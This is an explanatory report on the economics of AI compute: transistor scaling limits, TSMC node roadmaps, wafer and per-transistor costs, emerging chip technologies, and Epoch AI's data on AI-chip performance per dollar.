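# Will computing power keep getting cheaper? Chip manufacturing limits and new processor technologies

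## What a unit of compute costs and what could limit its price

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, counted in operations. For AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A processor's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Developers train AI models on AI chips, which are processors built or sold mainly for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training a large model takes so many operations that what a developer can afford to train depends largely on the price of each one.

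The price of a unit of compute has fallen for decades. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year after inflation, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Whether the price can keep falling depends on how chips work, what they cost to make and what buyers pay for them.

### How a transistor switches

A processor consists of billions of transistors, which are electrical switches in silicon. Each has a channel that can carry current and an electrode next to it called the gate. An energy barrier in the channel holds back the charge carriers until a voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and current flows.

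CMOS, the standard way of building digital chips, pairs two kinds of transistor. One connects the output to ground when the input voltage is high, and the other connects it to the power supply when the input voltage is low. Because only one conducts at a time, the circuit draws almost no current while it holds a value. It uses energy when the value changes, because the wires and gates connected to the output have to charge or discharge. That energy is proportional to their capacitance (the charge they take up per volt) times the square of the supply voltage, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Halving the voltage cuts the energy of each change to a quarter.

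### How a factory prints chips

Factories make many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the cycle that forms each layer of the chips. The factory lays down a layer of material, covers it with a light-sensitive film and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil. It then develops the film and etches away the material it no longer covers. The factory repeats the cycle with other masks to build the transistors and then the metal wiring above them.

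The whole process takes hundreds of steps, and each patterning step prepares the entire wafer for etching, so manufacturers charge by the wafer. Machines then cut the wafer into chips, test them and package the ones that work. In most large AI chips, the package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The share of chips that work is called the yield. The cost per transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it.

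A process node is one generation of this manufacturing, such as N3 or N2 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Each new node traditionally shrank every dimension to about 0.7 of its previous length, which halved the area of a transistor and let twice as many fit in the same space. The number in a node's name once matched the length of the transistor's gate, as Kogge notes in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2018), but it no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip.

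### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

People often confuse Moore's law, which concerns the number and cost of transistors on a chip, with Dennard scaling, which concerns the power they use. Both trends made each manufacturing node better than the last.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that at any given time there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also lowers the yield, and past some point the defective chips cost more than the sharing saves. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. Moore expected it to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975, extrapolating from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Transistor counts since the 1970s have grown a little more slowly, doubling every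 20 months by Kogge's fit.

Moore's law was originally about economics. If each doubling of the transistors on a wafer also doubled the wafer's price, buyers would still pay the same per transistor.

Robert Dennard and colleagues described the other regularity in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per node, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Then κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches κ times faster, and each switch takes 1/κ³ of the energy. Power per unit of area is the product of the three:

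κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

A new node therefore gave twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, nearly a threefold gain, for the same power and heat.

This stopped in the early 2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. Heat gives the charge carriers in a transistor a spread of energies, so a few cross its energy barrier even when it is switched off. According to the National Research Council, this leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold voltage, which measures the height of the barrier, drops by 100 millivolts. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, so for many generations the leakage was too small to matter. It began to constrain designers at roughly the 130-nanometre node, and by the 90-nanometre node it was adding noticeably to the chip's total power use. Engineers then largely stopped lowering the threshold, so they also had to keep the supply voltage up for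 the transistors to stay fast.

If the voltage stays fixed, a shrink cuts the energy per switch only to 1/κ. Multiplying transistor density, clock rate and energy per switch then gives κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ², so each node would double the heat per unit of area. Kogge dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004, when supply voltages stopped falling, chips had reached the limit of affordable cooling and clock rates stopped rising. Chipmakers turned to many slower processors working in parallel, an approach that GPUs take to an extreme. Transistor counts kept rising long after Dennard scaling ended.

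### The arithmetic of AI training

A language model is a set of large tables of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds it text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies the tables by a list of numbers that represents the token to produce a prediction (the forward pass), then compares the prediction with the text and works backwards to adjust the weights (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of about six operations per weight per token.

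Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so only the active weights count toward the computation per token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, states that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any token. Training it therefore takes about 220 billion operations per token.

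Almost all of those operations are table multiplications, but other steps take up much of the running time. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model, on Nvidia's V100 chip. Multiplying tables made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The remaining steps involve little arithmetic, and their speed depends on how fast numbers travel between memory and processor. In newer models, the share of running time spent multiplying tables depends on the design. Nvidia's report puts it at about 70% for Llama-3 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. In models like DeepSeek-V3, traffic between chips can take up to 60% of training time if engineers do not optimise it.

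The specifications of a current chip show why data movement matters so much. Nvidia's GB300 performs 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and reads 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, according to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip therefore has to perform about 310 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Multiplying two large tables of numbers achieves this because each number is used in many multiplications, while adding two lists falls far short because each number is used only once.

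### Number formats and utilisation

A number format sets how many bits represent each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The speeds below, in trillions of operations per second, are for Nvidia's GB300 and its successor, Rubin, which is now in full production.

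| Bits per number | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 35,000 |

Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits, so a claim about progress in chips means little without the number format. Some advertised speeds also assume "sparse" tables, in which a fixed share of the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on training with 4-bit numbers, halves Nvidia's sparse figure for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, to get the speed available for ordinary training.

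Even that speed is a peak, and training delivers only a share of it, called utilisation. Utilisation is the rate at which training performs the operations the model strictly requires, divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s in the chosen format. It differs from the share of time a chip is busy. A chip slowed by its memory can look fully occupied while its utilisation drops, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

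Reported values vary widely. The training run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached 21% in steady operation, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Nvidia's engineers got 1,233 trillion operations a second from each GB300 when training DeepSeek-V3, which is 49% of the chip's 16-bit peak or 25% of its 8-bit peak.

### The cost identity

These quantities combine into one formula:

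price per FLOP = (chip and system price + lifetime energy cost) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in use)

For a GB300 the inputs are as follows.

- System price: $55,600 per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* relays an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley of about $4 million for a rack of 72 chips.
- Time in use: 100 million seconds, or about 80% of four years. Leading chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports.
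- Energy: $4,900. SemiAnalysis puts the draw at 2.12 kilowatts per chip, with its share of the host computer, networking and cooling, and Epoch AI puts the average price of electricity for US data centres at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Peak speed: 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 16 bits.
- Utilisation: 35%, midway between the Beam run and Nvidia's result.

The chip and its share of the rack cost $60,500 over their life and deliver 8.75 × 10²² operations. That comes to 69 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $69 million.

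| Change | Price of 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | $0.69 |
| Utilisation of 21% | $1.15 |
| Utilisation of 49% | $0.49 |
| 8-bit numbers, same utilisation | $0.35 |
| Rack price of $5 million | $0.85 |
| Three years of service instead of four | $0.90 |
| Free electricity | $0.63 |

Electricity is only 8% of the total, though its share may be somewhat higher in practice. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility at peak draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, which would raise the energy bill to about $8,000, or an eighth of the total. The purchase price would still make up most of the cost.

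The identity leaves out buildings, the network between racks and the cost of borrowing. A gigawatt of servers typically requires $44 billion in capital, of which Epoch AI assigns $14 billion to things other than computing hardware. SemiAnalysis, which also counts the data centre and the cost of capital, estimates that a very large owner pays $2.31 per GB300 per hour, about a third more than the inputs above imply. At that rate, 10¹⁸ operations would cost the owner 93 cents, while a customer renting at the retail rate of $5.00 an hour pays about $2.

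### Three meanings of "limited by manufacturing"

The phrase can refer to the physics of the transistor. Engineers may be unable to make the switch smaller, or make it work on less energy, at any price. The end of Dennard scaling was one such limit, and the National Research Council expected any switch that controls current with an energy barrier to reach a similar one, whatever its material. The Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must release as heat, sets a much lower floor. In the identity, physical limits restrict how far the peak speed can rise and how far the energy cost can fall.

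The limit can also be the cost of making a transistor. In that case, transistors can still physically shrink, but the cost of a wafer rises as fast as the number of transistors on it, so the cost per transistor stops falling. The price of a chip with a given number of transistors would then stop falling too, even if every supplier sold at cost.

The limit can also be the number of chips that factories can make. When buyers want more than TSMC and the memory makers can supply, they bid the price up, whatever the chips cost to produce. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest such bottleneck in late 2025. Memory now accounts for about $2 million of the $7.8 million cost of a rack of Rubin chips, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. New factories can end a shortage in a few years, but they don't reduce leakage, and they make transistors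 cheaper only if the manufacturing process itself gets cheaper.

Forecasts of the price of compute divide into three broad views. The manufacturing-limit view is that the limits of existing chip manufacturing will soon stop the price from falling much further. The design-gains view is that better design of conventional chips and systems will keep lowering the price even if transistors hardly improve. The new-processor view is that processors based on a different physical principle, such as computing with light, will replace conventional chips and lower the price further.

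## The case that existing chip manufacturing is reaching its limits

People who think chip manufacturing is reaching its limits argue that each new process node shrinks transistors less than the last and no longer makes them cheaper. If so, a new node gives designers few extra transistors, each costing as much as before. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, a review of chip research for SemiAnalysis, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that progress in density, power and cost has slowed to a crawl, and that "it sometimes feels like Moore's Law has become Moore's Wall". The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues that designers have also made most of the gains available from better chip design.

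### Smaller gains in density

TSMC's own figures show how small the steps between nodes have become. The N2 figures come from TSMC's *Logic*, which summarizes a conference paper. Those for later nodes come from TSMC's announcement of A13 (TSMC, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Node | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
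|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 3 nm node | over 1.15× | +15% | −30% | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03× (logic only) | +3–4% | −8–10% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× | not disclosed | not disclosed | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | 2029 |

N2P is a version of N2 that runs 5% faster. Designers can use a node's gains to raise speed or save power, but they can't get the full improvement in both at once.

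N2 is TSMC's first node with nanosheet transistors, which leak less current because the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. TSMC now releases a new node every year for phones and personal computers, where customers care most about cost, and plans one every two years for AI chips, where customers will pay more for performance. A16 and A12 are for AI chips. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said A16 would be ready in 2026 but customers would not bring it to volume production until 2027.

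Each new generation of chip manufacturing, or node, traditionally doubled transistor density. If each node instead multiplies density by 1.2, doubling it takes about 3.8 nodes (log 2 ÷ log 1.2). TSMC's N2 and A14 nodes are almost three years apart, so at that pace density would double in about eleven years, compared with about two years under Moore's law.

The steps are small even when development goes well, as with TSMC's A14, which offers 20% more density. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that A14 test devices had reached close to 90% of their intended performance and that close to 90% of the test memories worked. N2 had reached more than 80% and 50% on the same measures in April 2023, more than two years before its production began, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. In November TSMC released a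 near-final design kit for A14, as Shilov reported in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026).

The power saving per node has held up while the density gain has shrunk. A TSMC slide described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* shows power efficiency rising 4.2-fold from N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028, or about 15% a year. Each of the four major steps saves about 30% of the power, which compounds to the 4.2-fold gain (1 ÷ 0.7⁴). Speed at the same power rises 1.83-fold, or about 6% a year. TSMC presented the slide as evidence that Moore's law is alive.

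A processor that moved from N2 to A14 at the same size could hold 20% more transistors and still use 10–16% less power, because each transistor would use 25–30% less. Its designers could use the saved power to run a faster clock. In the era of Dennard scaling, the same move would have nearly tripled its performance.

### On-chip memory

Processors keep the numbers they will need next in static memory (SRAM), which sits on the chip beside the arithmetic circuits. AI chips use a lot of it because fetching numbers from outside the chip is slow. The usual SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and its size has barely changed since 2020.

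When TSMC went from its 5 nm node to its 3 nm node, logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense. The memory cell shrank by 5% in the first version of the 3 nm node and not at all in the improved version, N3E, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. TSMC quotes chip density for a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If only the logic in such a chip becomes 1.6 times as dense, the whole chip becomes

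1 ÷ (0.5/1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1.23

times as dense. More than half of the improvement disappears. The effect had already begun at the 5 nm node. TSMC claimed a 1.8-fold shrink for it, but Apple's first phone processor on that node achieved 1.49, as SemiAnalysis reported in *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*. (Apple's A14 processor has nothing to do with TSMC's A14 node.)

The memory cell in TSMC's N2 process still measures 0.021 square micrometres, according to the company's *Memory*, and engineers fit 10% more memory into the same area by improving the design around the cells rather than shrinking them.

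TSMC expects its A14 process to end the stall in shrinking on-chip memory cells. The A14 cell will measure less than 0.017 square micrometres, according to 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper that TSMC prepared for the IEDM chip conference in December 2026. That is a reduction of about 19%, which makes the cells 1.24 times as dense and roughly matches the 1.23-fold gain in logic density. The stall was therefore not the hard physical limit some had feared. But one such shrink between 2020 and 2028 averages less than 3% a year, so designers who want much more on-chip memory still have to pay for more silicon.

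### Wafer prices

Transistors would keep getting cheaper despite slower shrinking if wafer prices stayed the same, but wafer prices have risen. TSMC does not comment on its prices, so every wafer price here is a press report or an analyst's estimate. Large customers such as Apple probably pay less than others.

If yields are similar, each transistor would cost about 30% more on TSMC's N2 process than on N3, based on wafer prices that several outlets reported in 2025. They put an N2 wafer at $30,000 and an N3 wafer at about $20,000, although Tom's Hardware put N3 at $18,500 in *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. Starting from $20,000, the wafer price rises 1.5-fold while density rises 1.15-fold, so the cost per transistor is 1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30 times as high.

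In October 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese outlet's report that N2 wafers would cost only 10–20% more than N3 wafers. The change in cost per transistor would then range from a 4% decrease to a 4% increase.

| Reported change in wafer price | Change in density | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| N3 at $20,000 to N2 at $30,000 | 1.15× | +30% |
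| N2 at 10–20% more than N3 | 1.15× | −4% to +4% |
| N2 at $30,000 to A16 at $45,000 | 1.07–1.10× | +36% to +40% |
| N2 at $30,000 to A14 at $45,000 | 1.2× | +25% |

The two reports about N2 can both be right. PhoneArena notes that the lower percentage is measured from a higher N3 price, $25,000 to $27,000 a wafer. That fits 董's August 2026 article *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, which reports that N2 wafers start at $30,000 and cost 10–20% more than N3 wafers. N2 transistors would then cost about the same as N3 transistors do today, but only because N3 has become 25–35% more expensive. They would still cost 30% more than N3 transistors did when N3 was new.

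Part of that increase comes from scarcity. TSMC reportedly raised the price of some N3 wafers by up to 15% in mid-2026 because customers wanted more than it could make, and plans to raise advanced-node prices another 5–10% in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*). A shortage can end, so these prices overstate how much more expensive manufacturing itself has become.

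The $45,000 wafer price is weaker evidence, since it comes from Taiwanese newspaper reports about nodes beyond N2. *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* (Tom's Hardware) applies it to A16, while *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (TechNode, 2025) applies it to A14, the 1.4 nm node. Under either reading, the cost per transistor rises by a quarter or more.

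### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

The technology analyst Ben Bajarin has made the most detailed public case that the trend has reversed. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and about $11 at A16. His cost model combines many uncertain inputs, and his range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars. He puts more weight on the increase than on the exact figures.

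Bajarin gives three causes. Equipping a factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. Manufacturers used to reuse 60–70% of their equipment at the next node, but nanosheets and new wiring have made much of it obsolete. Defects also ruin a larger share of large chips, because one flaw can make a whole chip unusable. The consulting firm IBS independently estimated that an N2 factory with the same capacity costs about $28 billion, about $8 billion more than a 3 nm factory, according to TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000 for each 2nm wafer*.

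According to *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023), an essay that relies on data from IBS, the cost per transistor stopped falling much earlier, in 2011 at the 28 nm node, and has risen since. Bajarin disagrees, describing the cost as nearly flat for years but still falling slightly until N3E.

The website Live in the Future calculated the cost per transistor from reported wafer prices and each node's maximum transistor density, and found that it fell until 2022.

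| Node | Year | Reported wafer price | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | $11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | $2.77 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | $1.18 |

By these numbers, the cost fell about 18% a year until 2011 and about 9% a year from 2011 to 2022. The cost figures are much lower than Bajarin's because they are calculated for perfect yield and the densest possible layout, which no large AI chip achieves.

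The 28 nm claim looks wrong even on less generous assumptions. Apple's 5 nm processor had 134 million transistors per square millimetre, 8.8 times the maximum density listed for 28 nm in the table's source. A 5 nm wafer cost 5.3 times as much as a 28 nm wafer, so each transistor was about 39% cheaper, unless yields were far worse at 5 nm. Large AI chips have worse yields than phone chips, so their saving was probably smaller.

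The estimates differ on when the cost per transistor stopped falling, but none shows transistors getting much cheaper at N2, which matters more for the near future than the exact date.

The end of cheaper transistors has a limited effect on the price of an AI chip. A whole 5 nm wafer reportedly costs $16,000 and has room for dozens of large chips. Nvidia builds the GB300 on a process from that family, and one GB300, with its share of the rack, costs a buyer about $55,600. Doubling the cost of the silicon would therefore add only a few per cent to the system price. Memory, other components and the sellers' profits make up most of the rest, and all of those could fall while transistors stayed at the same price. The effect on performance is greater, because designers can no longer count on each generation of chips having many more transistors than the last at little extra cost, as they could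 for decades.

### How much shrinking remains

Constantin also argued that shrinking itself would end within the decade, for two physical reasons. First, a very short gate cannot prevent thermal leakage. She cited a 2015 estimate that the minimum gate length is 4–5 nm, and expected the industry to reach it by 2030. Second, light cannot print details much smaller than half its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), expected light-based printing to reach its limit around 2029.

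In 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that physics left far more room for improvement than talk of limits suggested. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, despite repeated announcements that the trend was over, and the IRDS still projected large gains by 2028. After that, Veedrac wrote, manufacturers could stack circuits in many layers, and several new kinds of memory might replace the ones that had stopped improving.

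Veedrac judged in *The pace of progress, 4 years later* that the evidence "certainly favours Moore hitting issues". The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020. The old trend would have made them four times as dense as the M1, although the M1 had started above the trend and N2 chips had not yet gone on sale. Veedrac admitted underestimating how much the stall in SRAM would matter. There was also little news of most of the new memory technologies.

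The IRDS roadmap has also pushed back its forecast for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm, from 2028 in its 2021 edition to 2033 now. According to the roadmap, this is partly because engineers have found ways to fit more into the same area without finer wires and can combine several chips in one package. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay marks a plateau or a period when easier gains were available.

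The substitutes for shrinking transistors do less to lower the price of compute than shrinking did. For example, TSMC plans packages in 2028 that hold about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. These packages will put far more computing power in one place, but the customer pays for all ten chips, whereas a shrink used to provide the extra transistors on the same piece of silicon.

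Progress in energy efficiency has slowed less. Veedrac used the AI model Claude to estimate that AI chips performed about 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per unit of energy as four years earlier, a gain of about 30% a year. That is twice the rate TSMC reports for its nodes. If the estimate is right, about half the improvement came from chip design.

### Moving the power wires

Chipmakers have several changes planned that could keep density rising. The nearest is backside power delivery, which TSMC introduces with A16. In today's chips, power wires and signal wires share the space above the transistors. To separate them, the factory builds the transistors as usual, bonds the wafer face down to a blank one, and grinds away the back until only a few micrometres of silicon remain. It then lays the power wires on the exposed side. The power wires can then be thicker and more direct, so they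 lose less voltage, and the signal wires get more room on the front.

TSMC expects 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power, with 7–10% more density. 권 reported in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (2026) that Samsung measured similar benefits at its own 2 nm node, with 8% more speed or 15% less power. The extra bonding, grinding and wiring make the wafer more expensive, which makes the reported $45,000 price for A16 more plausible. Chipmakers can move the power wires only once, so later nodes such as A12 can refine the arrangement but can't repeat the gain.

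### Stacking the transistors

Today the two transistors of a CMOS pair sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits on top of the other, so the pair takes up roughly the area of one. Constantin estimates that this could double density. Ordinary shrinking at A14's rate would take almost four nodes to achieve the same gain.

Wong and colleagues call the CFET the next big change after nanosheets. At the 2025 IEDM conference, TSMC presented CFET memory cells and a ring oscillator, a loop of simple circuits used to test speed. Wong and colleagues judged this progress greater than anyone had expected. But all the nodes on TSMC's roadmap through 2029 use nanosheets, so CFETs are unlikely to reach volume production before the 2030s.

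It is less clear whether stacking would make transistors cheaper. Optimists point to flash memory, where manufacturers have kept adding layers for years. SK Hynix's latest flash has 321 layers, up from 238, and stores 44% more on each wafer with 30% more process steps. That works because the factory can etch one hole through about 120 layers at a time and form a memory cell at every layer the hole crosses. Logic circuits have a different, irregular pattern in each layer, so the factory has to print the layers separately. A CFET process would make transistors cheaper only if it doubled density without doubling the wafer price. N2, a much smaller change, reportedly raised the wafer price by half at first.

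### Replacing silicon in the channel

Silicon becomes harder to use as gates get shorter. When gates are shorter than about 10 nm, electrons increasingly tunnel through the channel of a transistor that is supposed to be off. To limit this leakage, engineers would have to make the channel much thinner than 5 nm.

Some materials, such as molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide, form sheets only a few atoms thick. Electrons tunnel through them less readily than through silicon of the same size, so a transistor made from them could have a shorter gate without leaking more current. Researchers have built such transistors in the laboratory, including one at Tsinghua University with a 0.34 nm gate, according to Constantin. In 2022, TSMC reported a nanosheet version with a channel one molecule thick.

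Mass production is a long way off. Wong and colleagues describe a series of problems that chipmakers would have to solve together:

- Growing high-quality sheets can take temperatures above 800 °C, which would damage other parts of a chip. Growing them elsewhere and moving them onto the wafer often tears or contaminates them.
- Metal contacts pass too little current into the sheets at the low voltages that products use.
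- One of the two kinds of transistor that CMOS needs still performs much worse than the other.
- Engineers have no reliable way to add the impurities that set a transistor's threshold voltage. The method they use for silicon damages the sheets.

Even TSMC's improved devices switch off less sharply than silicon. They need more than 100 millivolts to cut the leakage current tenfold, compared with a benchmark of about 60 for silicon. At present they would therefore need a higher voltage or leak more, which cancels the material's expected advantage. In a review, Veedrac writes that "novel nanotechnologies just have a really, really bad base rate," based on the failed memory technologies of the past few years.

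### Finer wires and cheaper printing

The resistance of copper wires rises sharply as they get very thin. Copper needs a lining to stop it from spreading into the surrounding material, and in a very thin wire the lining takes up much of the space. Ruthenium has less of this problem. The Belgian research centre imec expects chipmakers to start replacing copper with ruthenium between the A14 and A10 nodes, at least in the lowest layer of wiring. Samsung found that aligning the crystals in ruthenium wires cut their resistance by 46%, and in its simulations, signal delays in the wiring fell by about a quarter. Better wires make a chip faster and save power, but they don't add transistors.

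The most advanced factories print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), using machines that cost around $200 million each. A newer version, called High-NA, gathers light from a wider range of angles, so it can print finer lines in one exposure. Intel plans to use it for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028. TSMC plans to do without it through 2029, and Zhang called the High-NA machines "very, very expensive". The older EUV machines can print equally fine patterns if the factory exposes a layer more than once, but each extra exposure takes time and adds cost.

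According to Wong and colleagues, wires 16 nm apart may be about the finest that High-NA machines can print in a single exposure. This spacing corresponds to the 8 nm half-pitch that the IRDS now expects in 2033. It looks achievable, because Imec has already made two layers of ruthenium wiring at this spacing, with more than 80% of the test structures working. Finer wires would again require several exposures per layer or a new kind of machine.

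Nanoimprint lithography could make printing cheaper. The machine presses a patterned mould into a soft film, like a stamp, then hardens the film and lifts the mould off, which avoids the expensive optics needed to print with light. Canon has delivered its first machine, and the IRDS reports rapid improvement in defects, speed and alignment. The mould touches the wafer, so a speck of dirt or a small misalignment can spoil many chips. If manufacturers solved these problems for the most demanding layers, they could lower the price of a wafer at the same density, which none of the other planned changes does. But TSMC's plans through 2029 rely on the EUV machines it already uses.

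## How far chip design has lowered the price of compute

Supporters of the design-gains view accept much of the case about manufacturing. In *The Future of Computing* (2019), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told processor designers that "Moore's Law is Dead" and that process technology no longer helped them. He argued that accelerators, which are chips built for a narrow class of tasks, could still keep getting faster and more efficient. In a 2026 talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he said that Nvidia had made its GPUs 5,000 times as fast in 12 years. He credited most of that gain to shorter number formats, more complex instructions, sparsity and packages that join several pieces of silicon.

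A 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years is about a doubling every year. But the chips have also become much more expensive, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly.

### What buyers have got for a dollar

The most complete price data come from Epoch AI, which tracked sales of 24 AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

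performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

Each chip therefore counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it, so one that offers good value but sells poorly has little effect on the average. The fitted trend is a 49% annual increase in performance per dollar, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

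The growth was very uneven. The quarterly averages below are based on Epoch AI's figures for each chip, on a scale where 1 is the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
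| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. By the last quarter of 2025, most spending had already shifted to these chips, and the average rose only 2%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because the rise is concentrated in the middle of the period.

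Almost all of the gain in compute per dollar came from buyers switching to newer chips. Epoch AI models only one price cut, for the H100, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It keeps every other chip at a single price, so its price series would not reflect discounts on older chips.

Google's and Amazon's own chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's in these data, partly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. But they don't explain the trend, since Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up only 5% of spending at the end of 2025. For Nvidia's four main models alone (A100, H100, GB200 and GB300), the average rose 2.8-fold over the three years, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

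### Operations multiplied by bits

Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that a shorter format alone does not count as progress. For example, slides from a talk to the ACM, a computing society, list the speeds of Nvidia's A100 as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives the same result, 4,992 trillion.

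A developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones gets twice as many operations from an A100 for the same money, but the series doesn't include that gain. A format raises the score only if the chip runs it disproportionately fast for its number of bits. The GB300 does this with 4-bit numbers, scoring 60,000 compared with 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits.

That matters for the longest comparison Epoch AI makes, between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price after inflation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Spread over nine years, that is

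37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49

or 49% a year, the same as the trend since 2023. The P100 performed 21.2 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a score of 339. The GB300's 4-bit score is 177 times as high and its 16-bit score 118 times, so the 200-fold figure appears to rest on 4-bit arithmetic. Someone who trains with 16-bit numbers has gained about a third less, or 43% a year.

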